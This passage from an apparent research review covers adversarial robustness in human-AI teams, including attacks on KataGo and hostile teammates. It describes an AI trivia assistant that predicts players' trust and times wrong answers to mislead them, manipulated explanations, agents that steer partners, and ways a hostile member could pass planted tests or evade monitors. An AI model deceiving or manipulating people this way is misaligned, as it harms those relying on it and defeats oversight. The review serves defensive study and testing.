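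Suppose a teammate has a 30% chance of making such a response in the next few steps, based on the state of the kitchen alone. If the agent puts an onion within reach and the chance rises to 70%, the influence is 0.4. In a team of three, if the action doesn't affect the other teammate, the average influence is 0.2. The agent's reward is proportional to this average.

Influence does not always help the team, so the second stage adds a reward for steering play toward that of better teams. A network estimates how closely current play resembles each team in the pool, and each team has a quality score based on its results. If the pool has two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and play resembles both equally, its estimated quality is 0.6. If the resemblance later shifts to 80% for the better team and 20% for the worse, the estimate rises to 0.78, and the agent receives a reward based on the increase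 of 0.18.

Thirty people tested the agents in Overcooked. Ten each played with one agent, and the other 20 played in pairs, with one agent per pair. Sheng and Paleja compared their method with two existing ones in three kitchens and at both team sizes, for a total of 12 comparisons. They report significant improvements in four, all in kitchens where players depend heavily on one another. People still trusted the agents less than they trusted human teammates. The game waited for everyone to choose an action, so participants did not face the time pressure of a live contest.

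Influence is not bad in itself. Any teammate who moves first affects what the others do, and someone has to move first to keep the team from waiting at the gates. In the nested-training study, people reported less time pressure with the agent that had learned to lead.

But leading can also leave the person unable to object without losing the attack. Suppose the agent has already gone to the north gate and the person notices civilians there. Going south now scores 0, while following the agent still scores 8 because the score doesn't account for the civilians. If the person follows, the match log will show smooth cooperation.

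The rewards in Sheng and Paleja's method would not correct this. An agent earns an influence reward when its teammate responds with the action expected to change the situation most, as measured by things like the positions of players and objects. Holding still usually changes little, so an agent would rarely earn anything for getting a teammate to stop or hold fire. The quality scores depend on task results, so a team that won recklessly could become a model for the agent to steer towards. Designers could exclude such teams from the pool if they had counted harm separately.

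Ratings may not reveal the problem either. People called the level-2 agent adaptive, but in simulation it usually chose the recipe and its partner followed. If the same happened with people, they may have been doing much of the adapting themselves. An agent that predicts how people respond can also use that ability against them. The trivia assistant, for example, learned when to mislead its team.

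An agent can instead make a small first move and give way if the partner does not follow. The level-2 agents learned a version of this when their partners could make only some of the salads. They picked up one ingredient and watched how the partner responded. When the choice did not suit the partner, they switched in 61% of episodes. They succeeded in about a fifth of the episodes where they switched and in none where they persisted, so they gave way too rarely even in a kitchen with no safety rules.

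Testers could measure the danger by asking people for their plan before they see the agent's move, then having the agent lead towards a plan that is sometimes wrong. They could count how often people abandon a good plan to follow a bad one, and how often the agent gives way when people refuse. Neither 2026 experiment included an opponent, so neither shows how often an adversary could mislead the agent and, through it, the person.

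## Opponents that learn the agents' weaknesses

While a team learns to work together, an opponent may be training specifically to beat it. The team's average results are then a poor guide to how it will do against that opponent.

Suppose a team meets 20 opponents equally often. It wins 99% of its games against 19 of them and 5% against the other, so its average win rate is 94.3%. Its worst-case win rate, measured against the opponent that does best against it, is 5%, about 89 percentage points lower. The average is a reliable forecast only while the team keeps meeting these opponents equally often. Harm can vary in the same way, since a team that rarely hits neutral vehicles overall may hit them often against one particular opponent.

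In a realistic contest nobody can list every possible opponent, so testers cannot calculate the worst case, but they can train an opponent to look for it. If that opponent wins 80% of its games, the team's worst-case win rate is at most 20%. If it fails to beat the team, an opponent with more training might still succeed.

### Robots that lost to an opponent lying on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to exploit the weaknesses of simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. After the runner had learned through self-play, the researchers froze its policy and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's training. They call the new blocker's policy an adversarial policy, meaning one that has learned to make a particular agent fail.

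| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against a runner that cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | About 1% |

The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell without any contact. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to win. The attack stopped working when the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, so it must have depended on what the runner saw. Extra sensors may therefore help a team in ordinary matches while giving an opponent more ways to mislead it.

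Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversarial blocker could no longer deal with an ordinary one. Training against both worked better, although the ordinary blocker still won about 10 percentage points more often than before the retraining. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary had, this time by tripping the runner up.

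### The attacks on KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a stronger agent would be harder to fool. They used KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and can capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them.

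The researchers trained opponents against frozen copies of KataGo. Their software could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this adversary.

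The researchers then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much the program searches. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

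Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, so KataGo's results against strong opponents would not have revealed the weakness. KataGo had been in public use for years before anyone reported the weakness.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have used the attack against several Go programs. An opponent could therefore find a weakness by practising on a copy of an agent, then teach people to exploit it in the contest without a computer.

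### How far the defences held

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

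| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, the program played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every adversary it had met, as long as it could use a little search. But the ninth adversary, trained after the program's last round, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers then trained another adversary without using any of the intermediate versions of the program. This adversary used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program and produced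 the 81% and 4% in the table.

These adversaries all attacked rings, which differed in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a person. A novice can learn the general defence from a short explanation, but KataGo had learned to defend against particular forms of the attack. Removing the ring weakness might not be enough, because another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones needlessly.

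The defences did make attacks harder, and more search usually helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the adversary with the 65% win rate won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version when its search was reduced to one visit. However, the site notes that the technique is hard for people to learn and needs more precision against deeper search.

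Apparently, no later published test shows KataGo withstanding a newly trained adversary. A match in July 2026 does not settle whether it can. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. However, Shin had a two-stone advantage and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). That article attributes Shin's win in the second game to careful protection of his early lead and does not mention a ring attack.

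### What a human teammate might change

A human teammate might keep KataGo from losing. Amateurs beat the adversary, so a teammate with modest skill could notice that a ring of stones was in danger and override KataGo's next move.

The same person might also trust KataGo too much. In the games Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate just one move before losing the ring. A teammate who knows that KataGo is usually right would have good reason to defer to it. An alarm that went off when this estimate fell would often come too late to save the stones.

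Neither Go study paired a person with KataGo, so neither measured which effect is stronger. The amateurs who beat the adversary played alone, without a stronger player reassuring them.

Overriding KataGo can also lose games, because a person who disagrees with a much stronger player is usually wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's overrides reduce the team's win rate from 95% to 85% against ordinary opponents but raise it from 3% to 60% against the adversary. The overrides then raise the team's overall win rate only if the adversary plays more than about 15% of the games (10 ÷ (10 + 57)). Teaching the person about rings could lower this threshold, since they could then override KataGo only when a ring is involved.

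Researchers could ask people to approve or reject KataGo's moves against both ordinary opponents and the ring adversary. Half of the participants would see KataGo's estimated chance of winning, and half of each group would get a short lesson about rings. The researchers should count rejected good moves as well as rejected blunders, because a person who rejects every move would catch every blunder.

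### Unfamiliar teammates

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners that an agent has not trained with and cannot control. The agent has to expect odd behaviour even from honest partners. If some partners may be hostile, it also has to decide when odd behaviour is a sign of hostility.

Suppose one partner in 100 is hostile, and that 80% of hostile partners but only 5% of honest ones abandon their post during an attack. Among 10,000 partners, 80 hostile ones and 495 honest ones would leave. Only about 14% of those who left would be hostile, so an agent that stopped cooperating with a partner after one such incident would reject about six honest partners for each hostile one.

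The calculation requires an estimate of how many partners are hostile, which a real team may not have. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that researchers should specify how new adversaries enter a group, how varied they are, and how their number and type affect the reward. They also want tests to define success when some members are likely to work against the group. For example, a team might count as successful if it limits the damage from a hostile partner without abandoning honest partners who play badly.

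Training a hostile partner for such tests is harder than training an opponent. In a cooperative task, a partner can ruin the result by doing nothing, which reveals no particular weakness in the agent. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary adversary in a coin-collecting game learned to collect no coins, and every agent paired with it scored zero. The paper instead uses "rational" adversaries, which have to play in a way that would make sense with some partner. These adversaries found real weaknesses, and agents that trained against them became more robust. The experiments had no human players, but a rational adversary could help testers of human-machine teams find unfamiliar habits in a well-meaning teammate that cause an agent to fail.

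### Choosing the policy with the smallest regret

A team that cannot do well in every situation needs a way to choose between policies with different weaknesses. One option is to compare their regret, the difference between a policy's result in a situation and the best result any available policy could achieve there.

Suppose Blue must capture a flag but doesn't know which side the flag is on. The table gives invented capture rates for two plans, with the regret in percentage points.

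| Blue's plan | Flag on the left | Flag on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Search left first | 30% (regret 0) | 40% (regret 50) |
| Search right first | 20% (regret 10) | 90% (regret 0) |

If the flag is on the right, searching right first captures it 90% of the time and searching left first captures it 40% of the time, so searching left first has a regret of 90 − 40 = 50. The worst-case regret is 50 for searching left first and 10 for searching right first, so a team that wants to minimize it searches right first.

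A team that wants the best worst-case capture rate would choose the other plan, because 30% is better than 20%. The left flag is hard to capture with either plan, and regret penalises a plan only for doing worse than the alternative. Regret is useful if terrain or chance determines where the flag is. But if Red can put the flag anywhere, it will choose the left, so searching left first is better. Low regret can also hide serious harm, since a plan that injures ten bystanders has no regret if every other plan injures at least ten. Anyone using regret for safety therefore needs a separate limit on harm.

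*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) applied regret to a simulated game of capture the flag with three Blue agents, two Red agents and no people. The flag is at the end of one of three corridors. Red knows which one, but Blue must get close to see the flag. Blue initially estimates a 10% chance that the flag is on the left, 35% on the right and 55% in the middle.

The method trains each side against a growing pool of opponents:

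1. Each side starts with a few policies, in this case seven hand-written ones.
2. Every Blue policy plays every Red policy with the flag in each position.
3. From the scores, the software chooses a mixture of policies for each side.
4. Each side trains new policies against the other side's mixture and adds them to its pool.
5. The process repeats with the larger pools.

Blue trains most on the flag positions where its regret is greatest. However, the left position can never receive more than 15% of the weight, because Blue has reason to think it is rare. Without this limit, Blue might focus on an unlikely position and neglect the others.

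A capture scores +1 and a failure scores −1. If Blue captures the flag with probability p, its average score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. An average score of 0.47 therefore corresponds to a capture rate of (1 + 0.47) ÷ 2 = 73.5%.

The experiment covered only Blue's half of one round, with 24 repetitions against each of three fixed Red mixtures. Compared with training on Blue's original estimate, the method reduced worst-case regret by 0.15 to 0.18 points, equivalent to 7 to 9 percentage points in the capture rate. Average scores did not clearly differ between the two.

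Training on regret had no consistent advantage over training to maximise the worst-case score. On a second map, designed to separate the two methods, training on regret produced lower worst-case regret and training on scores produced a better worst-case score, so a designer still has to decide which measure matters more.

In this study, "worst case" refers to the position of the flag. Red's policies stayed fixed, and nobody trained a new Red team against the finished Blue team. The defended versions of KataGo also did well against opponents from their own training, so training against a growing pool of opponents cannot replace a test against a new one.

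### A procedure for adversarial testing

The Go experiments suggest a procedure that testers could adapt to a human-machine team:

1. **Freeze the team.** Fix the agents' policies, the rules for sharing control and any shields. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because retraining can introduce new faults.
2. **Train an opponent against it.** Let the opponent practise on copies of the frozen agents. Reward it for winning in some runs and for provoking collateral harm in others, since the two may require different attacks.
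3. **Record the failures.** Save the events that led to each one, whether anyone on the team noticed, and how much training the opponent needed.
4. **Retrain the agents.** Mix games against the new opponent with ordinary games, so that the agents do not forget how to play normally.
5. **Repeat the attack.** Freeze the new version and train the opponent again, until further training within the budget finds little.
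6. **Bring in an opponent the team has never met.** Train it separately, from a different starting point and against the final version only. If the developers then use its attacks to retrain the agents, they need another new opponent for the next test.

The procedure is harder with people, who cannot play millions of games and who keep learning between matches. Testers can train the opponent against teams that use surrogates in place of people, then try the attacks it finds on teams with real people. Some attacks will probably fail because a person notices something the surrogate missed. Others may do more harm because the person trusts the agent. An opponent trained only against surrogates will also miss weaknesses that only people have, so human testers should look for attacks too, as the two professionals did when they learned the routes of the *Quake III* agents.

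Training an opponent may also take too much computing to repeat after every change. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a tool that needs less computing and searches for varied situations in which agents fail, without training an opponent. Developers could run a search like this after small changes and train new opponents only for major versions.

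Tests must match the conditions in which the team will work. The nine-round version of KataGo lost 81% of games against the new adversary at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so a test with more thinking time would have made it look safe. A team that must sometimes act quickly needs a test at that speed, particularly if an opponent can force it to hurry. Even then, with enough matches to rule out luck, a good result means only that an opponent with a certain amount of training and access did not find a serious failure. Testers should report how much training and access the opponent had, so that others can judge whether a real adversary could have more.

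## Compromised teammates and false data

Unlike an outside opponent, which has to beat the team, a compromised teammate only needs people to believe its false reports and act on them. Each report that they discover to be false makes them less likely to act on the next. People soon learn to ignore a teammate that is always wrong, so one that is right most of the time is more dangerous.

A hostile teammate can look much like an honest one that makes mistakes. Suppose an honest teammate and a hostile one each give bad advice on 25 of 100 decisions, and the operator can check only 75 of the 100. If the honest teammate's errors fall at random, about six of them will affect decisions the operator cannot check. The hostile teammate can put all 25 of its errors there. Both are 75% accurate, but the hostile one can cause about four times as many errors that the operator cannot catch.

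An honest team member with false data can do the same harm. In TanksWorld, allies pass sightings along a chain, so one report of a nonexistent enemy would put that enemy on every map in the chain. The operator would see several tanks agree, even though they all relied on the same report. Replacing a tank that acted on the report would not help, because the replacement would receive it too.

### An assistant that misled trivia teams

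Musaffar and colleagues measured this kind of harm with 75 university students, who played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three, each with an AI assistant. In each round, the team chose a difficulty level and each player answered alone. The players then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question by text and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points given to members with the right answer, and everyone then learned that answer.

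Suppose each player has 100 points and gives 40 to the assistant and 20 to each of the three players. If the assistant and one player are right, the team scores 3 × (40 + 20) = 180 points out of 300. If only that player is right, it scores 3 × 20 = 60. The assistant's error lowers the score by 120 points, which equals the influence the players gave it (3 × 40).

The assistant was honest for the first ten rounds, with 75% accuracy. In the last 15, it predicted how the players would divide their points and used this to choose when to give a wrong answer. Its wrong answers sometimes matched those of the player with the best record so far, and agreement with a trusted player could make an error more convincing.

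Thirteen teams faced a version of the hostile assistant that predicted trust with a neural network trained on data from human players. Another 12 teams faced a version that used a psychological theory of trust. Both groups scored lower in the hostile rounds than expected from their first ten rounds. The drop was statistically significant with the neural-network version (p < 0.01) but not with the theory-based version (p = 0.12). The difference between the two was significant (p < 0.05).

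Harder questions do not explain the drop, since 47% of questions were hard before the attack and 49% during it. However, every team faced an attack, so the experiment had no comparison group that played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant. It also had no group whose assistant became less accurate at random. The study is good evidence that a hostile assistant can harm a team, but it cannot establish how much of the harm came from the assistant's timing.

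Under the data-driven attack, teams grew suspicious of the assistant and gave steadily fewer points to the answers it chose, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late, after significant harm. The teams also did not clearly shift their points towards their best player. Players gave the assistant more influence on difficult questions, where they were least likely to notice an error.

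When several language models took over dividing the points, the attack significantly reduced every model's score too. The models received the teams' records and chat, but not the trivia questions. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, partly because they had scored highest before the attack.

Each trivia question had one right answer, which the players learned at the end of the round. Someone defending a computer network may wait weeks to find out whether an alert was false, or may never find out. Slower feedback could hinder the hostile assistant, which used the players' record of right and wrong answers to predict their trust. But it could also help the assistant by depriving the players of the evidence that made them suspicious.

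### Trust as a count of successes and failures

The theory behind the less effective assistant treats trust as a kind of bookkeeping. A person's trust in a teammate is a number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta distribution, which is a family of probability curves over that range. Two numbers set the shape of the curve:

trust ~ Beta(1 + a × successes, 1 + b × failures)

The weight a represents how strongly the person reacts to a success, and b represents how strongly they react to a failure. Average trust is the first parameter of the Beta distribution divided by the sum of its two parameters. With no record of successes or failures, the distribution is Beta(1, 1), so average trust is 0.5.

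If both weights are 1, a teammate with 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones has a trust distribution of Beta(9, 3), with an average of 9/12 = 0.75. Three more errors in a row change this to Beta(9, 6) and lower the average to 9/15 = 0.60, which is still higher than people's trust in a stranger. The table shows the same calculation with failures weighted three times as heavily, and with a record ten times as long.

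| Record | Equal weights | Failures weighted three times |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 2 wrong | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The same, then 3 more errors | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| The same, then 3 more errors | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Weighting failures more heavily lowers trust below 0.5 after three errors if the record is short, but after a long record, three errors hardly change trust with either weighting. A compromised teammate that behaves well for long enough can therefore do a lot of damage before a simple count reveals a problem.

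Reacting strongly to failures also hurts the team when the teammate is honest. If failures count three times as much as successes, an honest assistant with 75% accuracy will eventually settle at an average trust of 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.5, the same as a stranger's. In the trivia study, average accuracy on hard questions was about 35%, so a team that ignored such an assistant would give up its best source of answers.

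Random errors can also look like an attack. If a team drops any assistant after three straight errors, an honest assistant that is wrong at random a quarter of the time has about a 15% chance of being dropped within 15 rounds.

Counting only recent rounds would solve the problem of the long record. With a window of five equally weighted rounds, an assistant that gave two right answers and then three wrong ones would have its score fall to 3/7, or about 0.43, however well it had done before. But five right answers would then clear its record, so a hostile assistant would only need to alternate between good and bad periods.

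People do not follow this bookkeeping very closely. When Musaffar and colleagues tested the theory, it predicted how players divided their points less accurately than assuming that everyone received an equal share. The abstract of another version of the paper is more favourable, placing the theory not too far behind the neural network. The formula is probably more useful for designing an automatic check, where its weaknesses are easy to calculate, than for predicting what a particular operator will do.

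### Making people abandon a useful assistant

An adversary can also make people distrust a teammate that deserves their trust. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 225 people recruited online. Participants identified birds in 26 pictures, first alone and then with advice from an AI model that was 96% accurate in testing. The researchers slightly altered 5 of the first 16 pictures so that the model named the wrong species. For some participants they chose which pictures to alter at random, and for others they chose pictures that people tend to feel sure about.

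The last ten pictures were unaltered, and the model was right about all of them. Participants who had seen it fail on the easy pictures agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust, although that difference was less certain (p = 0.07).

The effect was small, with the choice of pictures accounting for about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model. When the model contradicted a participant's first answer, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their minds. As in the trivia study, every participant faced an attack, so the experiment cannot measure how much the five errors reduced reliance in total.

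People can reasonably judge an assistant by its answers to questions they can answer themselves, but an adversary who knows this can cause errors on those questions. In a contest, a few such errors might persuade an operator to take manual control of an agent that was playing better than the operator could.

This attack complicates the choice of weights in the trust formula. If the model is right on the other 11 of the first 16 pictures, its average trust is 12/18 = 0.67 with equal weights and 12/28 = 0.43 when failures count three times as much. Weighting failures more heavily helps people drop a hostile assistant, but it also helps an adversary get rid of a good one. A team should find out why an agent failed before deciding how to respond. If somebody tampered with the pictures, the team should protect the camera feed, because replacing the model would achieve little.

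Asking an assistant to explain itself may not show whether it can be trusted. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) describes experiments on several tasks in which manipulated explanations could steer people towards chosen decisions. Participants often noticed nothing wrong with the explanations. A suspect teammate's explanation comes from the same source as its other messages, so it cannot serve as an independent check on them.

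### Drone crews with a hijacked pilot

A series of experiments on drone crews came closer to a military task. A navigator, a pilot and a photographer communicated by text to photograph targets on the ground. Participants played the navigator and the photographer and believed that the pilot was a computer program. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter in another room, who followed a script and used a restricted vocabulary. The experiments included a simulated attack but no learned agent.

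Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (2019), studied 22 crews over ten missions of 40 minutes each. Sometimes a screen lost its data, and sometimes the pilot failed and gave wrong information or took the wrong action. In the final mission, a simulated cyberattack hijacked the pilot, which then gave the crew false information about where the drone was going.

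Crews recovered better from display failures than from failures of the pilot. Demir and colleagues offer three possible reasons: display failures were more obvious, the pilot's odd behaviour took longer to recognise, and people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, and so let the failure continue. They left the hijack out of their analysis because it happened only once. Crews generally handled it poorly, but it came at the end of a long experiment, which may have made it harder.

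*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) included a similar hijack. The pilot flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was heading for the right one. The crew had ten minutes to notice, report the problem through a separate channel and get back on course to photograph the target. They could detect the deception by comparing the pilot's messages with the flight data on their own screens. If the attacker had also falsified that data, it would have matched the messages.

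In the same simulator, McNeese, Demir and colleagues found that trust was related to team performance (*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*). This is a poor reason to raise trust for its own sake, since crews may just trust a pilot more when their missions go well. During a hijack, the crew that trusts the pilot most would probably be the last to check its own screens.

### How well the defences have been tested

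Designers can add an independent check, limit the harm any one member can cause, plant test tasks, or train the people on the team. The evidence for each comes from a different kind of study, so the results in this table are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as observer | Records of the trivia games | Best models classified about 82% of samples correctly |
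| Limit on one member's influence | No experiment with people among these studies | Unknown |
| Planted test tasks | Simulation without people | Over 80% of missions succeeded, against about 60% without the tests |
| Training in communication | 30 drone crews | Crews overcame more of the pilot's failures |

Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, used records from the 25 trivia teams to test whether language models could tell if the assistant was hostile. They gave the models the chat, the members' choices and the influence points, but not the questions. With ten rounds of records, GPT-4.1 was right 81% of the time and o3 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. With five rounds, o3 did equally well. Five rounds is a third of the hostile period, though, so the assistant could do a good deal of damage before the warning.

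Detecting a hostile assistant faster, from a single round, was harder. Models without extra training called every round honest. After training on 50 rounds, a smaller model caught every hostile round but raised a false alarm in 17.8% of honest ones. The researchers therefore waited for several alarms before calling an assistant hostile, and a threshold of three gave the best accuracy, about 78%. That threshold suits a short game, but if false alarms were independent, an honest assistant would trigger three within 15 rounds about half the time, so a longer mission would need a higher threshold or a count that resets.

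The paper is inconsistent about whether the observer could see the correct answers. One passage includes the correct answer in each record, but according to another, the observer could not see it. This matters because an observer that knows the answers can count the assistant's mistakes, which a real team often cannot do. The observer also worked from old records of assistants that were not trying to deceive it. It has not been tested against an adversary that has practised against it, or with a live team that must decide whether to believe its warnings.

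Limiting a member's influence doesn't require anyone to detect the attack, but it also wastes good advice. In an invented example, players are right 40% of the time, an honest assistant 75% and a hostile one 20%. If each player gives the assistant 40 of 100 points, the expected score per player is 54 with the honest assistant and 32 with the hostile one. If the assistant is capped at 25 points, the expected scores are about 49 and 35. The cap therefore lowers the score by about 5 points in each honest round and raises it by 3 in each hostile round, so it improves the average only if more than about 64% of rounds are hostile.

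When one bad action can do lasting harm, such as firing near bystanders or disconnecting a hospital's network, a team could require a second member to approve it. The assistant's influence over routine decisions could stay the same. The second member needs a separate source of data, or one false report will lead both members to approve the action.

A team can test its members with planted tasks, to which it already knows the answers. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the Air Force's DASH events) simulates this in a surveillance team. Ground vehicles photograph objects, an AI agent classifies them, and a simulated human analyst helps with uncertain cases. A command centre lowers a member's trust score when its results disagree with the others'. If the score falls below 0.3, the member gets a planted task, such as classifying an image that the team has already identified.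 A member that fails is reinstalled, retrained or, in the analyst's case, replaced.

With the most vulnerable members and a moderate rate of attack, over 80% of missions succeeded. Without the planted tests, the same system immediately reinstalled or replaced any member whose score fell too low, and about 60% succeeded. The paper is inconsistent about the full system's success rate under the heaviest attack, giving about 80% in the abstract, 70% in the results and 60% in the conclusion. All three are far above the rate without defences, which was below 10%.

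These figures depend on compromised members failing the tests. A hostile member that recognised a test could answer it correctly, and in this system passing a test restores a member's trust score to the maximum. The trivia assistant would have done well on any test during its ten honest rounds.

The trigger for a test is also slow. Leaving aside a gradual decay over time, the published formula for trust is

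trust = (tasks in agreement + 10) ÷ (all tasks + 10)

A member that agreed with the others on its first 20 tasks would then have to disagree on about 70 in a row before its score fell below 0.3. Here too, a long record delays detection, so a team would do better to test members at random times as well, including those it trusts most, with tasks that look like ordinary work. Lu and colleagues suggest planting traps among the easy tasks, since an adversary who wants to destroy trust has most reason to attack those, but they did not test the idea.

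Training is the only one of these defences that researchers have tested on people who then faced an attack during play. Johnson and colleagues gave ten crews standard training, while ten others practised with a pilot that sent and requested important information sooner than usual. Another ten learned that the pilot was still in development and prone to malfunction, and practised repeating messages when it did not respond.

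The crews that practised prompt communication were more likely than the standard group to overcome failures of the pilot (p = 0.024). Perhaps people who expect regular information notice sooner when it is missing or wrong. However, the analysis combines the hijack with two kinds of misunderstanding by the pilot, so the benefit may not extend to deliberate deception.

Warning crews about malfunctions did not significantly improve their results. On a single question about trust, the warned crews reported more trust in the pilot at the end than the other groups did, even though the last mission had included the hijack. A longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. The warning may have led crews to blame malfunctions for anything strange the pilot did. Repeating a message is sensible when a program has misunderstood it, but during a hijack it wastes time while the drone flies towards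 the enemy. Training for adversarial tasks should therefore include both malfunctions and hijacks, and teach crews to check the drone's position on their own screens before repeating a message.

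## Supervising agents during play

The drone crews had only one pilot to watch, but someone who supervises several agents must notice which one is in trouble, understand what is wrong, decide whether to step in, and act in time. An adversary can add work or delay at every step.

| Step | What the supervisor does | How an adversary can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spots a change in an agent or its surroundings | Cause false alarms, or attack where the supervisor is not looking |
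| Understand | Works out what is wrong | Falsify the data on the screen, or make an attack look like a malfunction |
| Decide | Chooses whether to leave the agent alone, correct it or stop it | Create several emergencies at once |
| Act | Sends a command and confirms that it worked | Delay or block the command |

An opponent can make an operator intervene too late by causing several small delays, none of which would look like a serious attack on its own. Suppose an agent is driving a tank and will fire near a neutral vehicle in 12 seconds. The operator needs four seconds to notice, three to understand, two to decide and one to act, so the order to hold fire arrives with two seconds to spare. If an opponent uses a false alarm, a misleading sighting and a second emergency to add one second to each of the first three steps, the order arrives one second too late.

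### How many agents one person can manage

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required standard the fan-out. A common estimate of it uses two times that testers can measure. Neglect time is how long an agent can work alone before its performance falls below the standard. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. The estimate is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

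Suppose the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 15. After helping one agent, the operator has 60 seconds before that agent needs help again, which is enough to help four others. The limit is therefore 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 agents.

If an opponent changes tactics so often that an agent's instructions become outdated after 30 seconds, the limit falls to 30 ÷ 15 + 1 = 3 agents. An operator who still has five agents needs 75 seconds to attend to them all, so each agent spends 30 of every 75 seconds below the standard.

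An opponent can also lengthen the interaction time, for example by making each problem harder to diagnose.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 60 s | 15 s | 5 |
| Opponent halves the neglect time | 30 s | 15 s | 3 |
| Opponent doubles the interaction time | 60 s | 30 s | 3 |
| Opponent does both | 30 s | 30 s | 2 |

The formula usually gives too high a limit because it leaves out the time an operator needs, before helping an agent, to recall what it was doing. If each switch takes five seconds, the effective interaction time in ordinary play is 20 seconds and the limit is four agents. The limit drops to two against the opponent who halves the neglect time.

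The calculation also leaves out waiting time. It works if agents need help one after another, but if all five need it at once, the last one waits a full minute. Requests may rarely coincide by chance, but an opponent can make them coincide by attacking everywhere at the same time. At the limit of five agents, the operator is also busy every second and has no time to think about what the opponent is planning.

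The formula also assumes that the operator notices when an agent's neglect time has run out. An operator who doesn't notice will not go to help the agent. For safety, testers should measure neglect time against harm as well as performance, because an agent might play well alone for 60 seconds but endanger a bystander after 10.

Even a better formula would not give one number for every task. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the limit varies widely with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm. They also tested the effect of changing the number of drones. In two studies, a total of 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload.

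Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but after a small reduction, people tended to report at least as much workload as when the number had stayed the same. With changes of eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after reductions. Hunt and colleagues call the results for small changes modest, and the drones followed simple flocking rules with no opponent. Still, an operator who loses two drones to enemy fire may not immediately feel that the work is easier, and a large group of reinforcements could make the next failure easier to miss.

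### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

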